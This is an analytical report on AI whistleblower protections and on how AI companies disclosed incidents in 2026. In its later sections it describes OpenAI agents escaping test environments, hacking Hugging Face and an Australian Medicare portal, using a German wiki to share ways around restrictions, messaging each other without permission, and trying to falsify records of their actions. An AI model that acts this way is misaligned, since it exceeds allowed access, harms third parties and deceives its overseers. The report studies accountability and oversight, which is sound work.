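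The people who receive reports also work for the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's earlier policy sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. The new policy gives Compliance the central role but doesn't explain how independent it is of the lawyers and executives. Lawyers can also make the records of an investigation harder to obtain. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, mentions that hiring outside counsel may strengthen a claim of legal privilege over an investigation. If Pellman hired outside counsel and later fired the engineer, she might never obtain the documents that showed how the company had handled her warning.

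Whistleblowers often report to their employer first, which may be risky. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had gone to their employer first, as had the whistleblowers in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the SEC (95/75 against 5/25). The groups differ, so this is only a rough guide, but some difference is to be expected because an employer cannot punish a whistleblower it doesn't know about. Employees who report only internally could also lose legal protection, because the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's reward programme, does not protect them from retaliation.

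Companies still have commercial reasons to want good internal channels. AIWI's founder told Transformer that these channels catch problems early and can prevent scandals, and Debevoise advises employers to answer complaints promptly so that frustrated staff don't take them elsewhere. Keeping a complaint inside the company is good for the public if Pellman repairs the test environment, but bad if Pellman merely keeps the engineer talking until the model ships.

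The engineer's position would be different under Anthropic's published policy, which covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules. She would have to find a rule that the weak test environment broke. She could then report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees those rules, or to the company's president if the report was about that officer. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. When Anthropic published the policy in December 2025, it kept its rules for other kinds of misconduct private. It promised internal and external reviews of staff compliance with the policy, and it seems to let research partners use the reporting channel too.

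At that time Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one. An AI company that AIWI has not named even sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. What outsiders know about the unpublished policies comes mostly from the companies' own survey answers, which appeared alongside the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.)

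| Company's answer, November 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers safety concerns that break no rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technical measures protect anonymous reporters | Yes | Yes | Yes | None specified |
| Policy protects disclosure outside the company | Broadly | Broadly | Broadly | Only to a regulator |
| Deadlines for handling a report | None | No answer | Outcome within 90 days | None |
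| Contracts could deter public warnings about risk | Yes | No | Yes | No answer |

xAI said its policy would not have covered the engineer's concern, because the policy applied only to violations of laws and regulations. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it broadly protected disclosure to outsiders, which in the survey included journalists, but the clause it quoted mentions only government agencies. Google DeepMind called its policy public and pointed to Google's general code of conduct, which AIWI doesn't accept as a published whistleblowing policy.

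### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and it sets stricter rules for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the law's terms for staff at AI companies.

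A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical incidents include injuries caused by loss of control of a model and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. The engineer has only a forecast, so Pellman has nothing to report yet. Even actual deception during testing might not count, because the law excludes deception in evaluations designed to provoke it.

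A large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Officials could learn of the engineer's warning from the summary before an accident, but only if Pellman has assessed the risk and its summary includes her view as well as the conclusion management preferred.

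If the engineer wants to warn someone herself, SB 53 lets her tell the California Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Pellman may not retaliate or use a contract to stop her. As a large developer, it must also let her report anonymously inside the company and give her monthly updates on what it has done in response. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not commit to these updates. Kodama and Chen describe deadlines for companies but none for the Attorney General to answer a whistleblower.

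These protections for warnings about danger apply only to staff responsible for assessing or managing risk. An engineer who runs safety tests is probably covered, but one who maintains servers and happens to notice a hole in the test environment probably isn't. AIWI observes that OpenAI lets everyone use its anonymous channel, which may mean it treats all its staff as covered.

The engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe that Pellman's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who had predicted the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have struggled to argue that it could injure more than 50 people. She would have had a stronger claim to protection if she had wrongly predicted attacks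 on hospitals.

An older California law protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of any law to the government or to someone in the company who can correct it. SB 53 makes this protection more useful because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Pellman promises in its framework to test every model on a sealed network and fails to do so, it has broken the law, and even the server engineer is protected if she reports it.

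The drawback is that a vaguer framework gives staff less to report. Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argued in *Whistleblower Protections Comments* that a law tied to company policies would "perversely discourage" strong ones. A specific promise also exposes Pellman to fines of up to $1 million per violation. But one such fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so embarrassment may be the greater deterrent.

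Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Transformer compares SB 53 with SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which defined employees more widely and set a lower threshold for protected information. A defence of SB 53 is that it became law. AI companies strongly opposed SB 1047, though Anthropic and xAI eventually backed it. No individual AI company openly opposed SB 53, and Anthropic's head of policy praised it for requiring transparency without "prescriptive technical mandates".

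This defence may explain the narrower terms, but they still do harm. "Illusion" is a fair description for a server engineer who fears something smaller than mass casualties and can't point to a broken rule, but it is too strong for a safety tester who does fear mass casualties, because SB 53 gives her new rights.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and requires more detailed safety frameworks. Kodama and Chen call the two laws otherwise quite similar.

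An older New York law may matter more for the engineer's own warning. Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, though Bullock and Arnold also quote an Illinois law that protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. If the engineer worked in either state, she would probably be better protected than in California, and would not have to foresee 50 casualties to qualify.

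The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. Loss of control is one of the four risks that signatories must assess, so the code covers a possible break-out.

Signatories report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which oversees these models. They must report within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and the reports must analyse its root cause. Officials would learn much more from these reports than from a notice that an incident had occurred, but again the duty begins only after an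 incident.

The engineer could contact the AI Office herself through an online tool for whistleblowers, which opened in November 2025. Signatories have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. Since August 2026, people whose employment contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable rights under the EU Whistleblower Directive. The Directive also protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower, according to an appendix to OpenAI's policy.

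Unlike the US laws and bills discussed here, EU law sometimes protects whistleblowers who go to the press. It may do so if the authorities fail to act in time, the danger to the public is imminent, or the whistleblower reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, so the engineer still has to connect her fear to a legal duty. This should be easier than in the United States, because a developer that ignores a serious systemic risk may be violating the AI Act. Her location could be a bigger obstacle. If she works in San Francisco under a US contract, she can use the AI Office's tool, but her protection would come from Pellman's promise under the code rather than from legal rights under the Directive.

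### "Substantial and specific danger" in the federal bills

Federal law protects some AI whistleblowers, but mostly when they report on subjects other than AI risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, staff of publicly traded companies may be protected when they report securities or shareholder fraud. This could protect the engineer if Pellman were publicly traded and had told investors that its test environment was secure. It would be harder to apply to a danger that Pellman had never mentioned to investors.

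U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties, to fill this gap. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, and protect reports to regulators, the US Attorney General, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers. Staff could report violations of federal law, as well as a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

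The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. Bullock and Arnold explain that such protections depend on how serious and how likely the harm is, not on whether anyone has broken a rule. A general belief that AI is advancing too fast would probably fail this test. A log showing that the model escaped from four of 50 practice environments, together with a known weakness in the real one, would be much more likely to pass. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic before an employee may report it.

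The bill's wording about a company's failure to respond could undo much of the protection it offers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but warn that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. Suppose a company hears an employee's concern, adds one extra monitoring program and fires her a month after she writes to a senator. The company could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the law therefore did not protect her. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to settle what it means. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the wording.

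Another part of the bill might help her because it protects reports of security lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means", regardless of how the company responds. If the model could copy itself to an outside server once it escaped, she could argue that the weak test environment was such a lapse. No court has considered this argument, and it would fail if the model could escape without taking any valuable technology with it.

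If Pellman fired the engineer in retaliation, she could complain to the US Department of Labor and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She would need to show only that her warning contributed to the dismissal. If she won, she would get her job back, compensation and twice her lost pay with interest. Pellman could not require her by contract to give up these rights or take the case to private arbitration. Congress has passed similar laws for single industries, including nuclear energy and aviation, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

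Double back pay may be worth less than it seems, because AI staff receive much of their income as shares. Suppose a whistleblower earns $400,000 a year, loses $2 million in unvested shares when Pellman fires her, and wins her case after a year. Double back pay would be $800,000 if the shares were excluded. Gitau and colleagues report that courts have not settled whether unvested shares count towards back pay, so they want the bill to include them explicitly. They also propose that the law presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes a whistleblower within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help in cases like the disputed dismissals of 2026, where the company holds nearly all the evidence.

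The bill would probably not protect a researcher at an external evaluator who noticed the same weakness. Such researchers often work under a partnership between the evaluator and the developer, not as the developer's employees or contractors. The developer could end the partnership, so the evaluator would have a commercial reason to discourage the warning. The bill also places no duty on the officials who receive a report, so a senator's office could lawfully leave the engineer's letter unread.

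By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of these proposals. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, lists both the Senate bill and its House companion as pending. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had done so. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, was still a bill. The amendment will protect the engineer only if the final law includes it.

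The Great American AI Act is broader but would offer whistleblowers less. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published it as a draft for comment on June 4, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers would have to report critical incidents to a federal centre within the same 15-day and 24-hour limits as in California, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Large developers would also have to hire federally licensed auditors, who would send their findings to the centre. The whistleblower clause would cover only reports of violations of federal AI law, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

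For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. If this included SB 53's whistleblower terms, a safety tester in California would lose her protection for warnings about catastrophic dangers and gain a federal right to report only violations. California's general whistleblower law would presumably survive, because the draft exempts laws that apply to everyone, but that law also covers only reports of lawbreaking.

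In July Obernolte introduced some of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but as of mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

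### The White House Accord

While these bills were pending, the White House obtained voluntary commitments directly from the companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so companies may have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards.

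Missing these deadlines is not in itself illegal, so enforcement depends on public embarrassment and the government's goodwill. If Pellman had signed but never hired an auditor, most US whistleblower laws would not protect an engineer who told an official, because she would be reporting only a broken promise. She would be safer if Pellman had written the promise into its California safety framework, which the law requires it to follow, or had misled investors about it.

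An outside auditor could still be worth warning, because it might have the expertise to understand the test log and some access to check it. But SB 53 does not name private auditors as recipients. Unless Pellman authorised staff to speak freely to the auditor, it could accuse her of mishandling information, as OpenAI accused its researchers.

### Confidentiality and wider protection

Companies have serious reasons to restrict what staff may disclose. When OpenAI (2026) published its revised policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets and argued that its technology matters to US national security. Executives also fear that staff could release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing", in Transformer's words. A full account of how a model might escape could help an attacker, especially if the method uses an unpatched software flaw.

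Most of these arguments are about who should receive a warning. The engineer's log might contain the fact that the model can escape, the flaw it would use and details of Pellman's training methods. A regulator needs to know that the model can escape, and enough about the flaw to check this. A rival would most like the training methods. A secure government office could receive the whole log without giving anything to rivals or attackers, so secrecy is a poor reason to deny the engineer protection when she reports to that office. It is also a poor reason to protect only risk staff, or only warnings about disasters above a certain size.

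Bullock and Arnold recommend an office or hotline of this kind. Companies would have less reason to fear leaks, and whistleblowers could be more confident that someone would use their reports. In Ding's model, too, a confidential channel let developers warn defenders without speeding up their rivals. An office could still leak or be hacked, so companies would still have some worries.

Wider protection could make managers more guarded even if nothing leaks. Engineers at a frontier developer disagree about safety all the time, and OpenAI warns its staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. If every lost argument could become a report to the government, managers might write less down or invite fewer people to meetings about test results. The requirement of a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger limits this problem. It would exclude an engineer who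 only thinks the launch is a month too early, but not one who has a log of the model's successful escapes.

The companies' case against protecting whistleblowers is strongest for public disclosure, because nobody can take back a published flaw. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the EU's rule, and it seems reasonable if the whistleblower leaves out details that would help an attacker. Without some such protection, the engineer would have nobody else she could safely tell if an official ignored her report.

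Officials can also fail her without meaning to. Bullock and Arnold think handling warnings well may matter even more than protecting the people who send them, because by default a government may have no clear chain of command for passing warnings on. California's Attorney General already runs a general whistleblower hotline. If the engineer called it, someone would still have to recognise a danger to the public in a few lines of a test log, and know which office could ask Pellman to delay the launch.

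## The record of incident disclosure

An incident is easier to check than a warning because it happened outside the company and other people may have evidence of it. In 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents left their training or testing environments and entered or misused other people's systems. For three of these incidents, enough dates are public to compare when OpenAI knew with when everyone else found out.

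| 2026 | Hugging Face | German programming wiki | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | From May 24, mostly in June | June 19 |
| OpenAI's knowledge | July 20, with earlier signs from late May | "Weeks" before September 4 | August 12 at the latest |
| Notice to authorities | Hugging Face told the police before it knew whose agents they were | OpenAI reported to the European Commission, which has withheld the date | OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10 |
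| First publication | July 16 | September 4 | By September 24 |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face; OpenAI named itself on July 21 | Outside researchers, through Reuters | The Australian government |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. In none of the three cases did the public first hear of the incident from OpenAI.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach

Some accounts credit Hugging Face with revealing the breach and others credit OpenAI, because there were two disclosures. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). It had also gone to the police (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). On July 21 OpenAI announced that the models were its own. Its statement acknowledges that Hugging Face had disclosed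 the attack the week before (OpenAI, 2026), so the order is not really in dispute.

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI writes that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.) On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security staff to start shutting down a set of tests. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

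OpenAI went public a day later. thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gives the company "nonzero credit" for this, which seems fair. But by then Hugging Face had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, and the police had a report. OpenAI probably could not have kept its part secret for long, so its quick disclosure is little evidence of whether it would disclose an incident it could keep secret.

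The signs that preceded the Hugging Face breach are more troubling. In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing on July 7, four days before agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers.

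*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a team noticed in May that agents had been communicating, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not realise this or why it mattered. A warning can therefore get lost well before it reaches the company's lawyers, let alone a government. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. Nobody outside the company could have acted on them either, because they had not heard about the agents' behaviour.

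OpenAI did warn one outsider quickly. On July 6, a day after finding the intrusion, it told the maker of the software about the flaw the agents had used. This followed security teams' long-standing custom of reporting flaws privately to whoever can fix them. No comparable custom exists for an agent that misbehaves. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach primarily as a security issue. Staff who are unsure what kind of incident they have may also be unsure whom to tell.

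### The German wiki

The second incident began before the first but was disclosed later. According to tbreak's summary of the outside researchers' report, OpenAI's agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24. They used one of the wikis, a site for programmers, to trade answers to their tasks and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. The site's moderator, who began deleting the pages in June, was probably the first person outside OpenAI to deal with the problem.

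On September 4, Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said investigators who wanted a wider inquiry met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that breach.

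This is a decent reason for leaving the wiki out of the technical report, but a weaker one for leaving it out of the blog post that OpenAI published the same day, because the post also covers behaviour in training runs. It describes agents leaving notes in "some external system" where other agents find them, and gives an example that OpenAI calls hypothetical but highly representative of what it saw. Readers would have learned that agents sometimes communicate without permission, but not that they had taken over a stranger's website. It is unknown whether the post was written with the wiki in mind.

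Paganini (2026) points out in *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* that OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after the Reuters story. Willison asked whether the company had tried to cover it up, and said this part of the story made no sense to him.

The date when OpenAI filed its incident report about the wiki would help to answer him. The European Commission has confirmed the filing but not the date, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. If OpenAI filed the report in August, it told a regulator confidentially while saying nothing in public, which roughly matches the recommendation from Ding's model for dangerous findings. If it filed after September 4, the regulator may have learned of the incident from Reuters. The phrase "kept it under wraps" fits both cases, but only the second would be a failure to warn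 the authorities.

Five days after the Reuters story, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows the total, but a method that ecologists use to count fish could give a rough estimate. In an invented example, OpenAI's own review finds 20 affected sites, outsiders searching separately find 12, and six sites appear on both lists.

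The outsiders would then have found six of OpenAI's 20 sites, or 30%. If those 20 are typical, the outsiders' 12 sites are also about 30% of all the sites, so the total would be about 40. Even 40 would probably be too low, because both searches would tend to find the most conspicuous sites. The estimate needs both lists, so OpenAI would have to publish its own.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

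The Medicare incident is the best documented, because an Australian senator asked for the documents. On November 23 a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age used to reconstruct a timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. In all, OpenAI's agents reached four Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

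About 97 days passed before the public heard of it, in three stretches:

- For up to 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs that followed the Hugging Face breach.
- For at least 29 more days OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia.
- For about 14 days the Australian government knew, or could have known, and did not tell the public.

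On July 28, OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours later. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the matter.

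The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before sending agencies a full report, but conceded that it should have shared its early results.

The government was not quick either. Services Australia took until September 15 to confirm the weakness, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready to. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* on September 24 that the government had made the announcement. Officials can also have reasons to control when bad news comes out,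 even when, as here, they have no profit at stake.

### Reasons for waiting

OpenAI says it delayed telling the Australian agency because it was still investigating. Some of that time was surely necessary, since reporting a break-in that never happened would waste the agency's time and damage the company's credibility. But the explanation fits badly with what OpenAI did in July, when it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and published what it called preliminary findings the next day to help defenders. OpenAI could have sent the agency a similar note in August, naming the page and asking it to check its logs.

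It makes sense to delay publishing an unpatched weakness, because attackers could read about it, but not to delay telling the owner, who is the only one able to fix it. During those 29 days, anyone else who found the same hole in the portal could have used it.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. It had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, launched a major product, its Astra model, about three weeks later, and wrote to Australia shortly after that. Seetharaman and Satter report that the Astra launch came in the same week as the wiki story. News in August that an agent had hacked a government health agency would have reached customers just before the launch, as well as lawmakers who were already asking questions.

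The dates do not establish that the launch caused the delay. On August 26, about a week before the launch, OpenAI published a long technical report with several embarrassing disclosures, including that staff had let a suspicious test continue. If OpenAI had only been trying to keep bad news from affecting the launch, it would have delayed that report too. The email to Australia came six days after the wiki story. The story may have made it riskier for OpenAI to stay silent, or the investigation may have happened to finish then.

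Lawyers may have delayed disclosure for reasons unrelated to sales. OpenAI writes that the outside experts on the Hugging Face investigation, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting its outside counsel. This is ordinary practice after a breach, and it can help a company keep findings privileged, as Debevoise's guide for employers mentions. Lawyers thinking about future lawsuits will also usually prefer to wait for a complete account rather than release a partial one sooner.

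One pattern does fit the commercial explanation. OpenAI was quickest to disclose where someone else was about to find out, as the economic models predict of a company that discloses when staying silent is no longer profitable. Hugging Face had its own evidence and heard within a day. Services Australia had noticed nothing and waited at least four weeks. The wiki's edits were public, but nobody had connected them with OpenAI until researchers went looking in late August. However, the Hugging Face incident was also the most serious of the three by OpenAI's own assessment, and any responsible company would act fastest on the worst breach, so three cases are too few to tell whether commercial incentives or severity explains the timing.

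OpenAI's internal records, including drafts of its email to Services Australia, could show when the email was ready and who delayed it, if anyone did. The public can read Australian officials' text messages about the breach because a senator requested them, but she could not request OpenAI's messages in the same way.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining part of the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Readers would have found it hard to appreciate this scale from OpenAI's first statement, which referred to "models" and gave no number.

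The scope of METR's investigation did not include disclosure. OpenAI set the period to be examined as June 26 to July 13, so it ended three days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement were also out of scope. METR therefore could not report who at OpenAI knew what, or when they decided to make it public.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR writes that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI twice invited the researchers back, the second time to give them fuller records after they complained of gaps, which suggests that it was not determined to hide the facts.

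The more worrying admission is in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with developers, and it was aware that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting anyone in next time. It says that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this. Still, every evaluator that needs an invitation has the same problem, and most will not write a footnote about it. (Five weeks after the report came out, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the employee who dealt with METR.)

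METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder lists the access it thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts, the ability to run the models involved and interviews with staff. The interviews would be the most useful for questions about disclosure, but a company's lawyers would also be most reluctant to allow them.

### What the reporting laws produced

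OpenAI is confirmed to have sent a regulator only one incident report about these events, the wiki report to the European Commission. California may have received others under SB 53, but that law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. OpenAI's account of its response to the Hugging Face breach gives dates for its messages to Hugging Face but none for a message to any government.

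It is debatable whether SB 53 required an incident report. Nobody was injured, but the law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and METR found agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions, with some small successes. The law exempts deception during tests designed to provoke it, but this was a test of hacking ability, so the exemption may not apply. The deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could dispute that it did.

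If the law had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by August 27, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. California would have had no obvious reason to pass the report on to Australia. Requiring a company to inform its own regulator therefore does little to help a foreign agency whose server is vulnerable.

The main dispute in Europe is over the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible for the breach. If so, the law would exclude the systems that run with the fewest safeguards and that outsiders know least about.

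But the exemption may not cover the whole incident. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI was selling that model at the time of its report, though with safeguards that the test version lacked. The Commission could argue that testing a model already on the market does not make it a research model again. OpenAI could answer that the test used a different configuration. OpenAI's report about the wiki suggests that it either thought the duty applied or chose to report rather than find out whether it did.

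The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Comparing the two companies fairly would require knowing when each incident happened, when the company learned of it, when it gave notice and when it published. A simple count of incidents would not be a fair comparison, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents.

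Members of the US Congress have obtained less information by asking. Nolan reports that, according to Representative Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer when asked about cases similar to the wiki. OpenAI's August 31 reply to another lawmaker did not mention the two employees who had reportedly complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. By that date, OpenAI had also known about the Medicare breach for at least 19 days. Companies face no penalty for answering a letter from a member of Congress incompletely, so OpenAI can choose what to include, much as it does in a blog post.

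### Scores for voluntary promises

In 2023, before any of these laws applied, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included sharing information about AI risks with governments and with each other. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

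The company with the best score was thus the one whose agents broke into a government portal less than a year later, and the government did not learn of the break-in for 12 weeks. This does not make the scores wrong, because Wang and colleagues could grade only what companies had made public. Companies earned points for publishing policies and describing their practices, but hardly any information was public in 2025 about how they handled bad news that only they had. The method can also underrate a company that briefs officials in confidence, since it gets no credit for doing so.

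OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face breach includes deciding in advance who is responsible for notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but its outline of the new procedure sets no time limit. A deadline would make it easier to judge whether the company keeps its promise. If the limit had been 72 hours from the day the company linked an incident to its own agents, OpenAI would have met it for Hugging Face and missed it for Medicare by almost four weeks. No one outside the company could say whether it would have met the limit for the wiki.

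## Warnings issued by the companies themselves

OpenAI took weeks to tell an Australian agency about a break-in that nobody else had noticed. Yet frontier developers also disclose dangers that outsiders could not have found, and their leaders have warned about AI for years. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. He co-founded OpenAI later that year. In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

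### Marketing, or a costly admission

A company that warns its model is dangerously good at something is also claiming that the model is good at it. Newspapers that would ignore benchmark scores will report that a company fears its own product. Restricting access makes the product look more exclusive, and talk of superintelligence suggests to investors that the company may soon own something extremely valuable. If the danger is vague and distant, the company can issue such warnings without withdrawing any product from sale.

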